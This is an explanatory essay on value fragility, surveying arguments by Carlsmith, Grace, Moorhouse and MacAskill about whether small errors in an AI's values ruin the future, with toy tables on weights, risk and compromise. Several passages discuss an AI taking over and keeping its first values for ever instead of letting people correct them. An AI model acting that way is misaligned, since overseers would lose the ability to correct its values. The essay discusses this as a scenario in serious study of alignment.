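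An AI might also have some boredom, but too little. If each replay were worth 1 per cent less than the one before, the mind with experiences worth 100 and 99 would do better to switch on the third play. Even mild boredom would produce a lot of variety if there were enough good experiences to choose from. But Yudkowsky has suggested that aliens with much weaker boredom than ours might replay one experience with slightly different pixel colours, which would be novel by their standard but not by ours. So a small weight on novelty may be enough, but only if the AI agrees with people about what counts as new.

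In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument that small errors in an AI's values ruin everything. The closest he finds is known as *extremal Goodhart*. Two value functions may agree across all the outcomes people normally encounter, but they may no longer agree across the far larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. If the agreement breaks down completely, the future that scores highest on the wrong function will on average be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter.

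Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement would break down. He also points out that people's values differ too, so the argument seems to imply that almost anyone's ideal universe would be worthless to almost everyone else. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each see the other's universe as a waste. A person could not even trust her future self, whose values might shift a little after she read a book. Carlsmith expects many people to do much better than that with the future. The argument therefore needs either a limit or a reason why human values, unlike an AI's, would end up close enough together.

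He adds that some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with an experience machine. By their values, two of the futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless might be very good. People's values therefore differ on which factors can ruin a future, though this does not make those two futures acceptable to everyone else.

Small differences in values matter less when one side is easy to satisfy. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, gives the example of an agent that wants at least one paperclip and would be perfectly happy in a universe that another agent had filled with them. He also thinks that an AI could often avoid ruining the future for people by caring a little about how well it goes by human standards. This would help most if people's values take few resources to satisfy, and might not help much if they take galaxies.

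Grace also questions the assumption, in Yudkowsky's examples, that an AI takes over and keeps its first values for ever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. Laws and social pressure already restrain, to some extent, companies and political processes whose aims differ from those of most people, and Grace sees no obvious reason why AI must be worse. She thinks that even if correction eventually stopped, the result might be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable.

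### Two standards for an acceptable future

Grace could be right without Moorhouse and MacAskill being wrong, because a wonderful future may be worth only a tiny fraction of the best one. A trillionth of the energy from a billion galaxies is vastly more than people have today, but if value is proportional to energy, a civilisation that used it perfectly would still achieve only a trillionth of the value that was possible.

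Such fractions also depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, any given future for the Earth was then worth a billion times less as a share of the best possible future, although nothing about it had changed. A low share is therefore not in itself a sign of disaster.

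An "acceptable" future can mean one that avoids disaster, like Armstrong's adequate outcomes, or one that comes close to the best. The next table shows how much the choice of meaning matters in a toy case. A person has two goals that matter equally to her, and an AI divides a fixed budget between them using the wrong weights. In the middle column, her satisfaction with each goal equals its share of the budget, the value of her life is the product of the two satisfactions, and the AI maximises a weighted product. In the last column, her satisfaction with each goal is the square root of its share, the value of her life is the sum of the two, and the AI maximises a weighted sum.

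| Share of the best value | Weights on one goal that achieve it, product | Weights on one goal that achieve it, sum |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 2.6% to 97.4% | any, even zero |
| At least 50% (mostly great) | 14.6% to 85.4% | any, even zero |
| At least 90% (near-best) | 34% to 66% | 26% to 74% |

The 10 per cent line is an arbitrary threshold for avoiding disaster. At a weight of 5 per cent, her life has 19 per cent of the best value under the product and 74 per cent under the sum. Armstrong's range from 5 to 95 per cent therefore meets the lowest standard in both columns but not the highest in either. At zero weight, her life has no value under the product but still has 71 per cent of the best value under the sum.

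Choosing a standard also means deciding how much risk to take. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest divided equally between eutopia and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. They imagine someone who gives equal credence to three moral views:

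| Future | Linear view | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If she averages these scores directly, with eutopia as the best future and the terrible one as the worst, the cautious plan scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. If she first rescales each view by the min-max method, the ambitious plan scores higher, 0.17 to 0.14. The rescaling shrinks the third view's penalty for the worst future so much that the ambitious plan's lead on the linear view outweighs the cautious plan's lead on the other two. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that other methods also give conflicting results, so there is no neutral way to decide how much safety to give up for a chance of the best future.

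For someone setting an AI's weights, avoiding disaster is a more usable standard than achieving the best possible future, because people can recognise many disasters but know very little about the best future. Meeting this lower standard still leaves room for improvement later, provided the AI lets people change its values.

### Whether compromise widens the range

If nobody can find the right weights, different groups might each pursue their own idea of the best future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives an example in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wants, although the majority has only about one galaxy in 20 billion.

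A tiny share can therefore meet even the near-best standard for values that are easy to satisfy, but not for linear values. If two groups with linear values split the galaxies equally, each gets half of what it could have had, and a group with 5 per cent of the galaxies gets 5 per cent. Such groups can do better only if they find what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a *hybrid good*, such as beings who are both blissful and wise. If a hybrid were 90 per cent as good for each group as its own favourite use of the same resources, the two groups with equal shares would each rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

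Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear groups would often find such hybrids, because each group probably wants resources used in a very specific way. Similar groups may even have less to offer each other than dissimilar ones. A single act of worship cannot satisfy two people who worship different gods, but either of them might easily strike a deal with an environmentalist.

Under Nash's rule, the outcome also depends on when people bargain. People who bargained today might be content with goods they soon have enough of, such as comfort and security. If they waited until they were rich enough to have all of these, they would be bargaining only over their desires for ever more resources, which are much harder to satisfy together.

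Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the future may be worse for her than if he had never existed. On views that count suffering heavily, a small share of resources spent on such threats could outweigh most of the good in the future, or make the future worse than extinction. Even a threat that nobody carries out can move resources away from people with better values.

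Compromise also fails if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans something that a minority values highly. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about trade and moral agreement have raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. He and Moorhouse recommend working hard to prevent threats, and giving easily satisfied views a small share of resources, since other groups would hardly notice the loss.
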